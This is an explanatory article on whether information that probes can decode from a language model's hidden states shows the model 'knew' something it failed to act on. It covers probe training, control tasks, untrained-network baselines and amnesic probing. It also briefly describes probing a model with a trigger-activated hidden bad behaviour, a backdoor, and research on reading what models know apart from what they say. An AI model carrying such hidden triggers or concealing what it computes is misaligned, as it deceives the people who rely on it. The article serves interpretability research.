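# Whether decodable information shows that a language model knew what it failed to act on

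## What is claimed when someone says a language model knew but did not act?

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Companies use such models to build chatbots, coding tools and software agents. Researchers often report that a model "knew" a fact but answered or acted as if it didn't. Sometimes their evidence is a classifier that can read the fact from the numbers the model computes while it runs. Sometimes the model stated the fact itself, in written reasoning or in reply to a separate question. People disagree about whether such evidence justifies the word "knew", partly because saying that a model knew something involves several claims.

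Suppose a hospital has a language model check prescriptions. A doctor enters two drugs that can cause severe bleeding when taken together, and the model approves them. An engineer later feeds the model's internal numbers for that prescription to a classifier, which flags the combination as dangerous. The engineer concludes that the model knew the combination was dangerous and approved it anyway.

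So far the engineer has shown that a classifier can detect this dangerous combination from the model's internal numbers, which might be the basis of a useful alarm. The conclusion that the model knew but did not act goes well beyond that result, and judging how far beyond requires some understanding of what those numbers are.

### From text to an answer

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer, the usual design for a language model. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. A token's list after each layer is the sum of its list before the layer and the outputs of the layer's two parts, attention and feed-forward. The attention part brings in information from the lists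 of earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms each list separately.

Researchers call the list of numbers for one token at one layer a hidden state. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on medical cases. The model has 28 layers, and each hidden state contains 3,584 numbers. A prescription of 50 tokens therefore produces 1,400 hidden states, or about five million numbers.

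After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a matrix, which yields one score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If "dangerous" has a score of 2, "safe" has a score of 1 and all other scores are too low to matter, the probabilities are 73% and 27%. The software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text, and the model computes the next one.

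A probe is a small classifier researchers train to predict some property, such as danger, from a model's hidden states. A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts.

### Scoring a classifier

Suppose a probe scores ten drug combinations between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more danger. The four that are actually dangerous score 0.90, 0.80, 0.45 and 0.30. The six safe ones score 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

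Many probing studies report accuracy, the share of cases that the probe labels correctly. Others report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the share of dangerous-safe pairs in which the dangerous combination has the higher score. Matching every dangerous combination with every safe one gives 24 pairs, and the dangerous one scores higher in 23 of them. In the remaining pair, the dangerous combination scores 0.30 and the safe one 0.40. The AUROC is therefore 23/24, or about 0.96, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0.5 is guessing.

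A hospital needs a yes or no for each prescription rather than a ranking, so somebody has to choose a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous combinations that set off the alarm, and specificity is the share of safe ones that do not.

| Alarm above | Dangerous ones flagged | Sensitivity | Safe ones let through | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 6 of 6 | 100% |
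| 0.42 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| 0.28 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 5 of 6 | 83% |

The probe and its AUROC are the same in every row. At a threshold of 0.50, the probe still misses half the dangerous cases, even though it ranks cases almost perfectly. This matters for reports of hidden knowledge because researchers may score the probe by AUROC and the model's answers by sensitivity. Basu and colleagues did this when they compared the probe's AUROC of 98.2% with the model's sensitivity of 45% and called the difference a gap between knowledge and action.

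### Five claims in one sentence

The engineer's conclusion about the prescription contains at least five claims:

1. The danger is decodable: a probe can predict it from hidden states, better than chance, on combinations that were not in the probe's training data.
2. The model computed the danger, and the probe did not work it out for itself.
3. The model uses the information, meaning that the information has a causal effect on something the model does.
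4. The model knows that the combination is dangerous.
5. The model failed to act on that knowledge when it approved the drugs.

Decodability is the easiest of these to test, but it is a narrow claim. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a study of probes on reasoning text, points out that a probe's accuracy applies only to one target at one position in the text. Even if a probe can decode the danger at the end of the prescription, the danger may not be decodable where the model begins its verdict. A failed probe also doesn't show that the information is missing. Some probes in the study did not train reliably, which the paper attributes to the readout procedure.

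It is harder to tell whether the model or the probe worked out that the drugs are unsafe together. The hidden states encode the words of the prescription, and a flexible enough probe could learn from its own training examples which drugs should not be combined. It would then be using the hidden states only as an encoded copy of the input. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) lists this among the known limits of the method.

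A probe can also detect something other than what its name suggests. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a probe predicted from hidden states whether a model would fail on a question, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.72. The average failure rate of five other models on the same question was a better predictor, at 0.86 to 0.93. The paper concludes that the probe mostly detected how difficult the question was, which is little evidence that the model sensed its own ignorance.

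Even if the model did compute the danger, the result may play no part in its reply, because a layer can write information into a hidden state that no later step reads. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* accordingly treats probe accuracy as a measure of decodability and makes no causal claims. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) uses "know" more loosely, defining a model as knowing a label to the degree that a linear classifier can predict the label from a hidden state. Researchers can define the word this way, but then "the model knows" means only that the danger is decodable, and readers who assume the ordinary meaning will infer more than was measured.

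A model can use information without knowing it in the ordinary sense. It might use the information that a drug combination is dangerous only to make its reply a little more formal, and few people would call that knowing. What else knowledge requires is partly a philosophical question, but most people would expect the model at least to recognise the same danger when the doctor enters the drugs' brand names.

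Finally, saying that a model failed to act on information requires a standard for what acting on it would have been. In games, payoffs provide that standard. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the payoff that the best response to a model's extracted belief would have earned with the payoff the model actually got. The hospital case has no such standard unless the instructions make clear what the model should do. If the prompt asked only whether each dose was in the normal range, approving the drugs was not a failure to act.

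A model can also produce the wrong word because of how it picks tokens. With the probabilities given earlier, 73% for "dangerous" and 27% for "safe", a model that draws at random from them approves the drugs about one time in four. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) points out that a model can pick a plausible word that leaves few true ways to finish the sentence, and cannot then take it back. After "Pluto is the smallest", GPT-4 went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, when it is the second largest. The paper adds that a model may choose a single wrong answer over a correct one that can be worded many ways, because the probability of being correct is spread over all those wordings.

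### Where the talk of knowing comes from

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an early and influential report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI system that guards a diamond and includes a predictor of what a security camera will show. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera and the predictor correctly forecasts the faked picture, then in some sense it "knows" about the tampering, since it could hardly have got the picture right otherwise. This argument depends on the forecast being correct, which is evidence that the predictor used the information. In the hospital case the output was wrong, so the engineer cannot argue this way.

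Christiano and colleagues also saw why reading out such knowledge would be difficult. Suppose developers train a second component to answer questions about what is happening in the vault. It might learn to translate the information in the predictor into answers, or it might learn to predict what a human watching the video would believe. Both strategies give the same answers on training examples that humans can judge correctly.

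Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to real models in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They gave a model each yes-or-no question twice, once with "Yes" attached and once with "No". Without using any correct answers, they then searched for a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden states that assigned the two versions probabilities adding up to one, with one version clearly favoured. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment for bias towards one option. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real ones, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy on that model did not fall.

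They presented this as a first step towards finding "what language models know, distinct from what they say". The misleading-prompt result supports that phrase better than the four-point difference in average accuracy, which is small, although most of the models they tried were not misled. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) later drew attention to the method's assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after researchers subtract the plain difference between "Yes" and "No". The most prominent feature may be something else.

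Azaria and Mitchell did use correct answers. They trained a classifier on hidden states for true and false statements about five topics, tested it on a sixth, and got average accuracies of 71% to 83% depending on the model. They expected this to work because they hypothesized that a model needs some notion of truth to predict what comes next. For example, a correction is more likely after "The sun orbits the Earth" than after a true sentence. This is an argument that the model uses information about truth. They put "knows" and "believes" in quotation marks in the text of the paper, but the title has no quotation marks.

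Pfeffer and Sutton (2000) used the phrase "knowing-doing gap" as the title of a management book about firms that do not do what they know they should. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *BALROG*, a benchmark of six games. In one of them, the dungeon adventure NetHack, models often left the dungeon shortly after the start, which ends the game at once, and often died from eating rotten food. When the researchers asked about these actions in a separate conversation, the models correctly described both as potentially fatal.

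Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2024) adopted the phrase in *LMAct*, a benchmark that shows models up to 512 complete examples of expert play. They observed that leading models can discuss chess like experts, but the models almost always lost to a deliberately weakened version of the chess program Stockfish, and more examples did not help. They connected this with "know-how", the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for practical ability as opposed to knowledge of facts. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured the gap in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* by comparing models' written reasoning with their choices in simple gambling tasks.

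Both game benchmarks tested what a model knew by asking it direct questions, not by using probes. This avoids the worry that a classifier, rather than the model, worked out the answer. But asking about rotten food also introduces the topic. During a game, when no one asks, the model may compute nothing about the risk, even if it could state the fact when asked. Probes applied at the moment of the move could help settle whether it does, which is one reason the two lines of research have begun to merge.

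The models in the 2024 examples are also now old. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models correctly judge that a task needs an external tool and whether they then call one. It measured the gap as the share of cases with a correct judgement but a wrong action, minus the share with a wrong judgement but a correct action. The gap was 42.58 percentage points for one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 and 1.96 for the version that reasons before it answers. A gap near zero can hide mismatches that cancel out, but a drop this large suggests much of the gap in this setting came from answering without reasoning first.

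### What depends on the word

If the hospital's model had no information about the bleeding risk, its developer should supply some, through training data or a drug database. If the model had the information but didn't use it in the answer, more data may change nothing, and the developer has to work on the connection between the information and the answer. If the answer was an unlucky random draw, the developer should change one setting. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* that agents fail for different reasons, which call for different remedies. In their text-based grid worlds, models often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. They caution that such measurements do not by themselves identify the cause of a failure.

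The word "knew" also shifts blame. When we say a person knew, a mistake becomes negligence or a lie, and a model that "knew" about the bleeding risk looks as if it concealed something. The developer looks worse too, for not having read the warning in the model's hidden states before the doctor relied on the answer. The claim also matters for regulation. Basu and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act and draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which they read as assuming that people who can see inside a system can correct its errors. A hospital that acts on that assumption might install the engineer's probe as a safety alarm. If the probe had only memorised which drug names go badly together, the alarm would not go off for a dangerous drug missing from its training data.

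## What does a probe's accuracy measure?

Whether the engineer's alarm would go off for a new drug depends on what the probe learned in training. A pharmacist first labels several hundred prescriptions as dangerous or safe. The engineer runs each one through the model, leaving the model unchanged, and saves one hidden state from the same place every time, such as the last token at layer 14. The engineer then sets some of the prescriptions aside for testing and trains the probe on the rest.

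### Building a probe

Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies every number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. For a yes-or-no property, a method called logistic regression turns this sum into a probability:

p(dangerous) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, w · h is the weighted sum and b is the constant. The penalty for each training case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. Training adjusts w and b to make the average penalty small.

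Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose training on the first four prescriptions below gives the probe weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of −0.5.

| Prescription | Hidden state | Label | w · h + b | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | (3, 1) | dangerous | 1.5 | 82% |
| Training 2 | (2, 0) | dangerous | 1.5 | 82% |
| Training 3 | (1, 2) | safe | −1.5 | 18% |
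| Training 4 | (0, 1) | safe | −1.5 | 18% |
| Test 1 | (4, 2) | dangerous | 1.5 | 82% |
| Test 2 | (1, 1) | dangerous | −0.5 | 38% |
| Test 3 | (0, 2) | safe | −2.5 | 8% |
| Test 4 | (1, 3) | safe | −2.5 | 8% |

With all weights at zero, every probability would be 50% and the average penalty would be 0.69. The trained weights reduce the average penalty to 0.20. On a graph, these weights define a straight line between the dangerous and the safe prescriptions. All four training cases are on the correct side of the line, but one of the four test cases is not, so the test accuracy is 75%.

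Only the test accuracy is informative. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, a flat boundary can perfectly separate almost any 3,585 points, whatever their labels, so a probe trained on a few hundred prescriptions would reach 100% training accuracy even if the labels were random.

The engineer also has to choose a layer and a token. A model with 28 layers allows 28 probes for each token, and the one with the best test accuracy may owe its score partly to luck. On 50 test cases split evenly between dangerous and safe, a probe that guesses at random scores 60% or more about one time in ten. The best of 28 independent guessing probes would do so about 95% of the time. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real risk is smaller, but careful researchers avoid it with cross-validation. They split the training cases into parts, train on all but one, score the probe on the part left out, and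 repeat this for every part. They choose the layer with the best average score and only then use the test cases.

### What processing can add

Suppose the engineer does all this and gets a test accuracy of 90%. It is tempting to conclude that the model worked out the danger, but a theorem from information theory gives a reason for caution. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y. According to the data-processing inequality, for any function f,

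I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing can lose information about Y but cannot add any. The model computes its hidden states from the prescription by a fixed procedure, so they contain no more information about the danger than the text does.

"Information" has a statistical meaning here. The words "warfarin" and "aspirin" on a prescription determine whether the combination is dangerous, even if the reader has never heard of either drug. With enough labelled examples, a classifier given only the text could therefore match any probe's accuracy. The 90% accuracy may reflect only what the probe learned from the pharmacist's labels.

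Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues took this argument further in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They proved that if no two sentences produce the same hidden states, a sentence's hidden states contain exactly as much information about any label as the sentence itself. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that finds a property and one that learns the task itself, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can.

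Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show the limits of this view. They probed BERT, an early language model from Google, for parts of speech in eleven languages, and compared it to a plain table with one list of numbers per word. BERT's hidden states did better in only five languages. In some others, such as Basque, the estimated advantage was negative, although by the theorem the true advantage cannot be below zero. The estimates came from imperfect probes with limited training data, so they partly reflected how hard the information was to read. The researchers recommended that the field study "ease of extraction" instead.

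Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offered a way to define this. They use the example of an enemy's encrypted messages, which contain full information about the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. Their definition starts with a set V of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes. H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can reach without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach when it sees X. The usable information is the difference:

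I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this equals the ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing can increase it, just as decryption does.

Four equally common prescriptions show this. The two dangerous ones have hidden states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the two safe ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two numbers determine the label, so they contain one bit of information about it. But no straight line separates the dangerous cases from the safe ones. The best logistic regression gives every prescription a 50% chance of being dangerous, so the usable information for a linear probe is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, the result is 1 for every dangerous prescription and −1 for every safe one, and a linear probe can then recover the whole bit. Drug interactions are somewhat like this, since the danger of aspirin depends on what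 else is on the prescription.

The best argument for linear probes is that they can do little combining of their own. When one succeeds on a property that depends on a combination of features, the model has probably done the combining, although linear probes can still memorise. The same limitation makes a probe's failure weak evidence that the information is absent. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a property stored in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information but low usable information.

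### Catching a probe that memorises

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for the part of speech of each word in English text, with 45 possible tags. They also created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always have tag 17. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

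| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was only a tenth of a point more accurate on the real task, but it could memorise nearly all the meaningless tags. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of those tags right. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words.

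Pimentel and colleagues objected that memorising is part of learning a language, so a good probe should not be penalised for it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported that its own probing method scored 74.48% on the random tags. That score would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task is due to the probe alone. Both objections are reasonable when the question is what a model knows about grammar, but for the hospital's alarm, memorising is a failure.

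A control task has to account for whatever the probe might be exploiting. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often with hidden states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test this, the researchers retrained the probes with labels shuffled among hidden states at the same position. The original probes had a higher AUROC than these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone did not explain their success.

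### Counting the effort

Accuracy also doesn't measure how difficult it is to extract the labels from the hidden states. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats probing as a communication problem. Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. Alice therefore needs fewer bits when the probe is confident and correct, but Bob needs the probe to decode the labels, so the total message length must account for the probe too.

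One method, online coding, avoids sending the probe. Alice sends a first batch of labels uncompressed. She and the recipient then train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on all the labels sent so far before each further batch. With eight yes-or-no labels, the first two take one bit each. If the probe then assigns the correct answer a probability of 90% on each of the remaining six, those take about 0.15 bits each and the total is about 2.9 bits. If the probe has found no pattern and stays at 50%, the total is eight bits. The total is therefore smaller when a probe can learn the property from the hidden states with few labels.

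The other method, variational coding, includes the bits needed to describe the probe in the code length. Voita and Titov used it on the task from Hewitt and Liang, with a larger probe. At ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, but the code lengths differed much more, at 85 and 470 kilobits. During training, the method also removed units the probe did not need. Of two hidden layers with 1,000 units each, it kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

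At the layer that contains only ELMo's word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). The code was still shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits against 267 for the random ones. Online coding gave similar results throughout. A short code is better evidence than high accuracy that the hidden states have a simple structure matching the labels, but it doesn't show that training created this structure, which might already be present in the input.

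### Catching what was there already

To test what training contributed, researchers train the same kind of probe on the hidden states of an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. Random weights still mix the tokens together, and a probe can often decode a good deal of information from the result. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's trained word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's own second layer. In a similar comparison by Voita and Titov, training made more difference for identifying types of phrase, raising accuracy from 77.6% to 86.4%. Even there, reporting only the 86.4% would greatly overstate what training contributed.

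A text-only classifier picks up surface cues in the input. If doctors write longer notes on risky prescriptions, a classifier that counts words may do as well as the probe. But equal scores can hide information that the hidden states add, because the classifier and the probe may each be right 80% of the time on different cases. *Conditional probing* (2021) addresses this by training one probe on the baseline features alone and another on the baseline features plus the hidden state. Any improvement must come from the hidden state.

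The comparison also depends on the choice of text classifier. A probe can easily beat a classifier that only counts words, but a large classifier trained on many labelled prescriptions may learn the pharmacology itself. If that classifier matches the probe, the language model may still have computed the danger, but the probe's accuracy is no longer evidence that it did.

Many studies also train a probe on shuffled labels, which is a weaker check than a control task. When the labels are shuffled case by case, the same drug pair can be dangerous in one prescription and safe in the next, so memorising pairs no longer helps. A probe that memorises pairs and a probe that reads danger would both do badly on the shuffled labels, and the check can't tell them apart. Shuffling is mainly useful for finding mistakes in the experiment. If a probe trained on shuffled labels still beats the best constant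 guess by a clear margin, information about the test cases has probably leaked into training.

Related cases can cause such leaks even when the labels are correct. If warfarin and aspirin appear together in ten prescriptions, a random split will probably put some of those prescriptions in training and others in the test. The engineer should keep all ten on the same side of the split. To find out whether the alarm works for new drugs, the engineer should also keep every prescription with certain drugs out of training.

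Some researchers train the probe on different material from what they test it on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a model with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off, such as a particular year in the prompt. The probe's weights were the difference between the average hidden states after "yes" and after "no" to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe separated triggered from normal prompts with an AUROC above 99%, and it cannot have memorised examples of the trigger because it had seen none. But MacDiarmid and colleagues argued that the two kinds of prompt were so far apart in the hidden states that many directions would separate them, so the result is weak evidence that the probe had found a representation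 of danger.

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) studied a model trained on small programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. The training text showed the grid before and after each program but never in between. They trained probes to read the in-between grids from the model's hidden states, and trained other probes to read the grids that would result if the commands had different, invented meanings. Jin and Rinard proved that if the invented meanings are at least as easy to probe for, in a sense the paper defines, then higher accuracy for the real meanings must be partly due to the model's training. They found evidence that the model represented the in-between grids.

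This is more demanding than random labels, because the invented rules have structure too. It is hard to apply outside artificial worlds, since someone has to know what the text would have looked like under different rules. Jin and Rinard ask what language would look like if "dog" were an adverb, and it would be almost as hard to write the text of a world in which aspirin thickens the blood.

### Faults in robot arms

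An appendix to *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on sensor readings from industrial robots, applies several of these controls at once. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B recordings of robot arms and trained probes to predict whether a recording contained a fault and, separately, which of six faults it contained. For the probes, they fitted logistic regressions to hidden states from every layer, each reduced to 256 numbers. They chose the layer by cross-validation and kept all questions about the same recording on the same side of every split. They also asked the model itself about the same test cases and let it reason before answering.

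| | Is there a fault? | Which of six faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained model | 83% | 49% |
| Same kind of probe on an untrained network | 84% | 52% |
| Classifier on simple sensor statistics | 83% | 30% |
| The model's own answers | 37% | 13% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 17% |

Averages, minimums and maximums of the sensor readings predicted faults as well as the probe did, and so did an untrained network. Without the second and third rows, the first column would look like a striking case of hidden knowledge, because the probe beat the model's answers by 46 points and a probe trained on shuffled labels by 34. The model reported a fault in every recording and was right in 37% of cases. Always answering that there was no fault would have scored 63%, so 63% is a fairer baseline for the probe than 50%.

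The hidden states made the type of fault easier to read, but any network of that design would have done the same. A probe on the untrained network did slightly better than one on the trained network, and across three repetitions with different random seeds both averaged 45%. Comparing the trained network's probe only with the sensor statistics would have been misleading, because its 19-point lead suggests that the model had computed something from the readings.

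*FactoryBench* describes its result for fault presence as a "read-out failure", meaning that the information was in the model but did not get into the answer. That is true in a sense, but the information was also in the sensor readings, and an untrained network would fail to report it just as badly. The 46 points are the difference between the scores of a classifier trained on labelled recordings and a model that had to answer without examples. *FactoryBench* acknowledges this difference in its appendix, and also notes that its confidence intervals are wide and that it tested only one model, so training may have contributed something too small for the study to detect.

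### A score that survives the controls

Suppose the engineer's probe does better than this and gets 90% on drugs missing from the probe's training data. A good text classifier trained on the same cases gets 65%, and so does the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the model. The probe cannot have memorised the new drugs, and random mixing by untrained layers does not account for the extra 25 points. The most likely explanation is that the model learned something about these drugs in its own training and its layers turn this into a form a linear classifier can read. This result would establish that the danger, or something closely tied to it, is decodable, and would be good evidence that the model did part of the computation.

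The probe might still be detecting only that warfarin is a risky drug in general. It would score well anyway if most prescriptions with warfarin in the data were dangerous. The engineer can check by testing the probe on a prescription that combines warfarin with a harmless moisturiser. If the probe flags that prescription too, it has not detected the interaction.

Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to show that information is present, compare layers and find hypotheses to test, but not to claim that a model uses the information.

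## Can a probe find information that the model never uses?

Researchers can test this by training a network on a task for which some piece of information is useless, then probing for that information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy ran this test with verb tense in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020).

### Useless information that stays readable

Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether the second of two English sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An encoder turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier made the judgement from the two lists. The usual training data for this task consist of 392,702 pairs in a mixture of tenses. The researchers picked out 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help a network trained on these pairs, because it was the same in all of them. For comparison,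 they trained identical networks on the same number of pairs from the ordinary data.

They then froze the encoders and trained probes to tell past from present in other sentences. The probes could not succeed by memorising verbs, because the test sentences used different ones. For one encoder, the probe was 82.9% accurate after ordinary training and 82.8% accurate after training in which tense was useless, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also tested whether probes could tell if the subject or the object was singular or plural, and they used four encoder designs. The two accuracies never differed by more than 2.6 points. One weakness is that they sorted the sentences with automatic rules, which matched the existing tense labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included by mistake.

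Most of the tense information came from outside the task. The encoders started with pretrained word embeddings, which are lists of numbers for each word computed beforehand from a large body of text. When the researchers started from random embeddings instead and used all the ordinary data, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Some tense information remained, but whether tense was useful for the task still had little effect on the probe's accuracy. With equal amounts of training data, the probe got 63.8% after ordinary training and 63.1% after same-tense training.

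The researchers avoided the sorting problem by using an artificial task. The network read two strings of a's and b's and had to say whether they began with the same letter. In half of the strings, the researchers inserted a c at a random place after the first letter, where it was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. They also varied the network's size from 10 to 600 hidden units. All sizes did the task equally well, but the c was harder to detect in the smaller networks, perhaps because they had less room for irrelevant details. If so, language models have plenty of room for such details, since they use thousands of numbers per token.

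A network can still use information that doesn't help it, though. The c might slightly affect the network's answers without ever improving them. Ruling that out requires changing the hidden states and observing how the network behaves.

### Removing information from hidden states

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed deleting a property from a model's hidden states to see whether its behaviour changes. They used a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

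1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Subtract from every hidden state the part that the probe responds to.
3. Train a new probe on the changed hidden states and repeat, until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the model on the changed hidden states and measure its behaviour.
5. Do the same after removing equally many random directions, and compare.

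If a probe has weights w, removing its direction changes a hidden state h into

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

The four training prescriptions from the earlier example, with the probe's weights of 1 and −1, show what one round does.

| Label | Hidden state | w · h | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | (3, 1) | 2 | (2, 2) |
| dangerous | (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 1) |
| safe | (1, 2) | −1 | (1.5, 1.5) |
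| safe | (0, 1) | −1 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The old probe now gives all four prescriptions the same score. But the numbers are still higher on average for the dangerous ones, and a new probe could rank the dangerous prescription higher in three of the four dangerous-safe pairs. A second round would turn every hidden state into (0, 0), which would also delete everything else the hidden states encoded. Real hidden states have many more dimensions, but each round can still destroy unrelated information, which is why the comparison with random directions matters.

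As another check, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. If performance recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the earlier drop.

They tested BERT, which predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They removed properties from its last layer, where each hidden state has 768 numbers, and measured how often BERT still produced the right word. Before any removal, it was right about 94% of the time. The task was easy because BERT could see the word it had to produce in this experiment.

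| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
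| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe of BERT predicted with 83% accuracy whether a word ended a phrase, yet removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Removing information about fine-grained part-of-speech classes ruined them, although a probe predicted those classes only slightly more accurately than phrase endings. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal, but six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

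BERT did use phrase endings in some conditions. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase endings lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. Removing phrase endings did the most harm at the sixth of the twelve layers. The researchers suggest that BERT processes phrase boundaries in earlier layers. If so, the probe on the last layer was detecting information that BERT had already used. A probe that finds the danger in the last layer of the hospital's model might also be detecting information that the model used only in earlier layers.

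### Testing the removal

The part-of-speech result is questionable because the experiment removed 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and even removing that many at random lowered its accuracy by over a third. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, and this time INLP needed to remove 765 directions. BERT was right 14.6% of the time after the targeted removal and only 4.9% after the random one. Because the targeted removal did less damage, the result was no evidence, by the method's own standard, that BERT used parts of speech.

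By then, *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, had introduced a more precise method. It relies on a proof that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every class. The "if" direction holds because, for the usual penalties, a linear probe's average penalty is at least as large as it would be if every hidden state were replaced by its class average. When those averages are all equal, the probe would then receive the same input every time and could only make a constant guess.

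In the four prescriptions, the dangerous hidden states average (2.5, 0.5) and the safe ones (0.5, 1.5), so the averages differ by (2, −1). Projecting out this direction, instead of the probe's, turns both the dangerous pair and the safe pair into (1, 2) and (0.4, 0.8). This single step has removed the label completely from these four hidden states and kept the rest of the variation. This simple version is called mean projection. LEACE first rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, then projects out the directions correlated with the labels and undoes the rescaling. Among all linear edits that make the averages equal, it changes the hidden states least.

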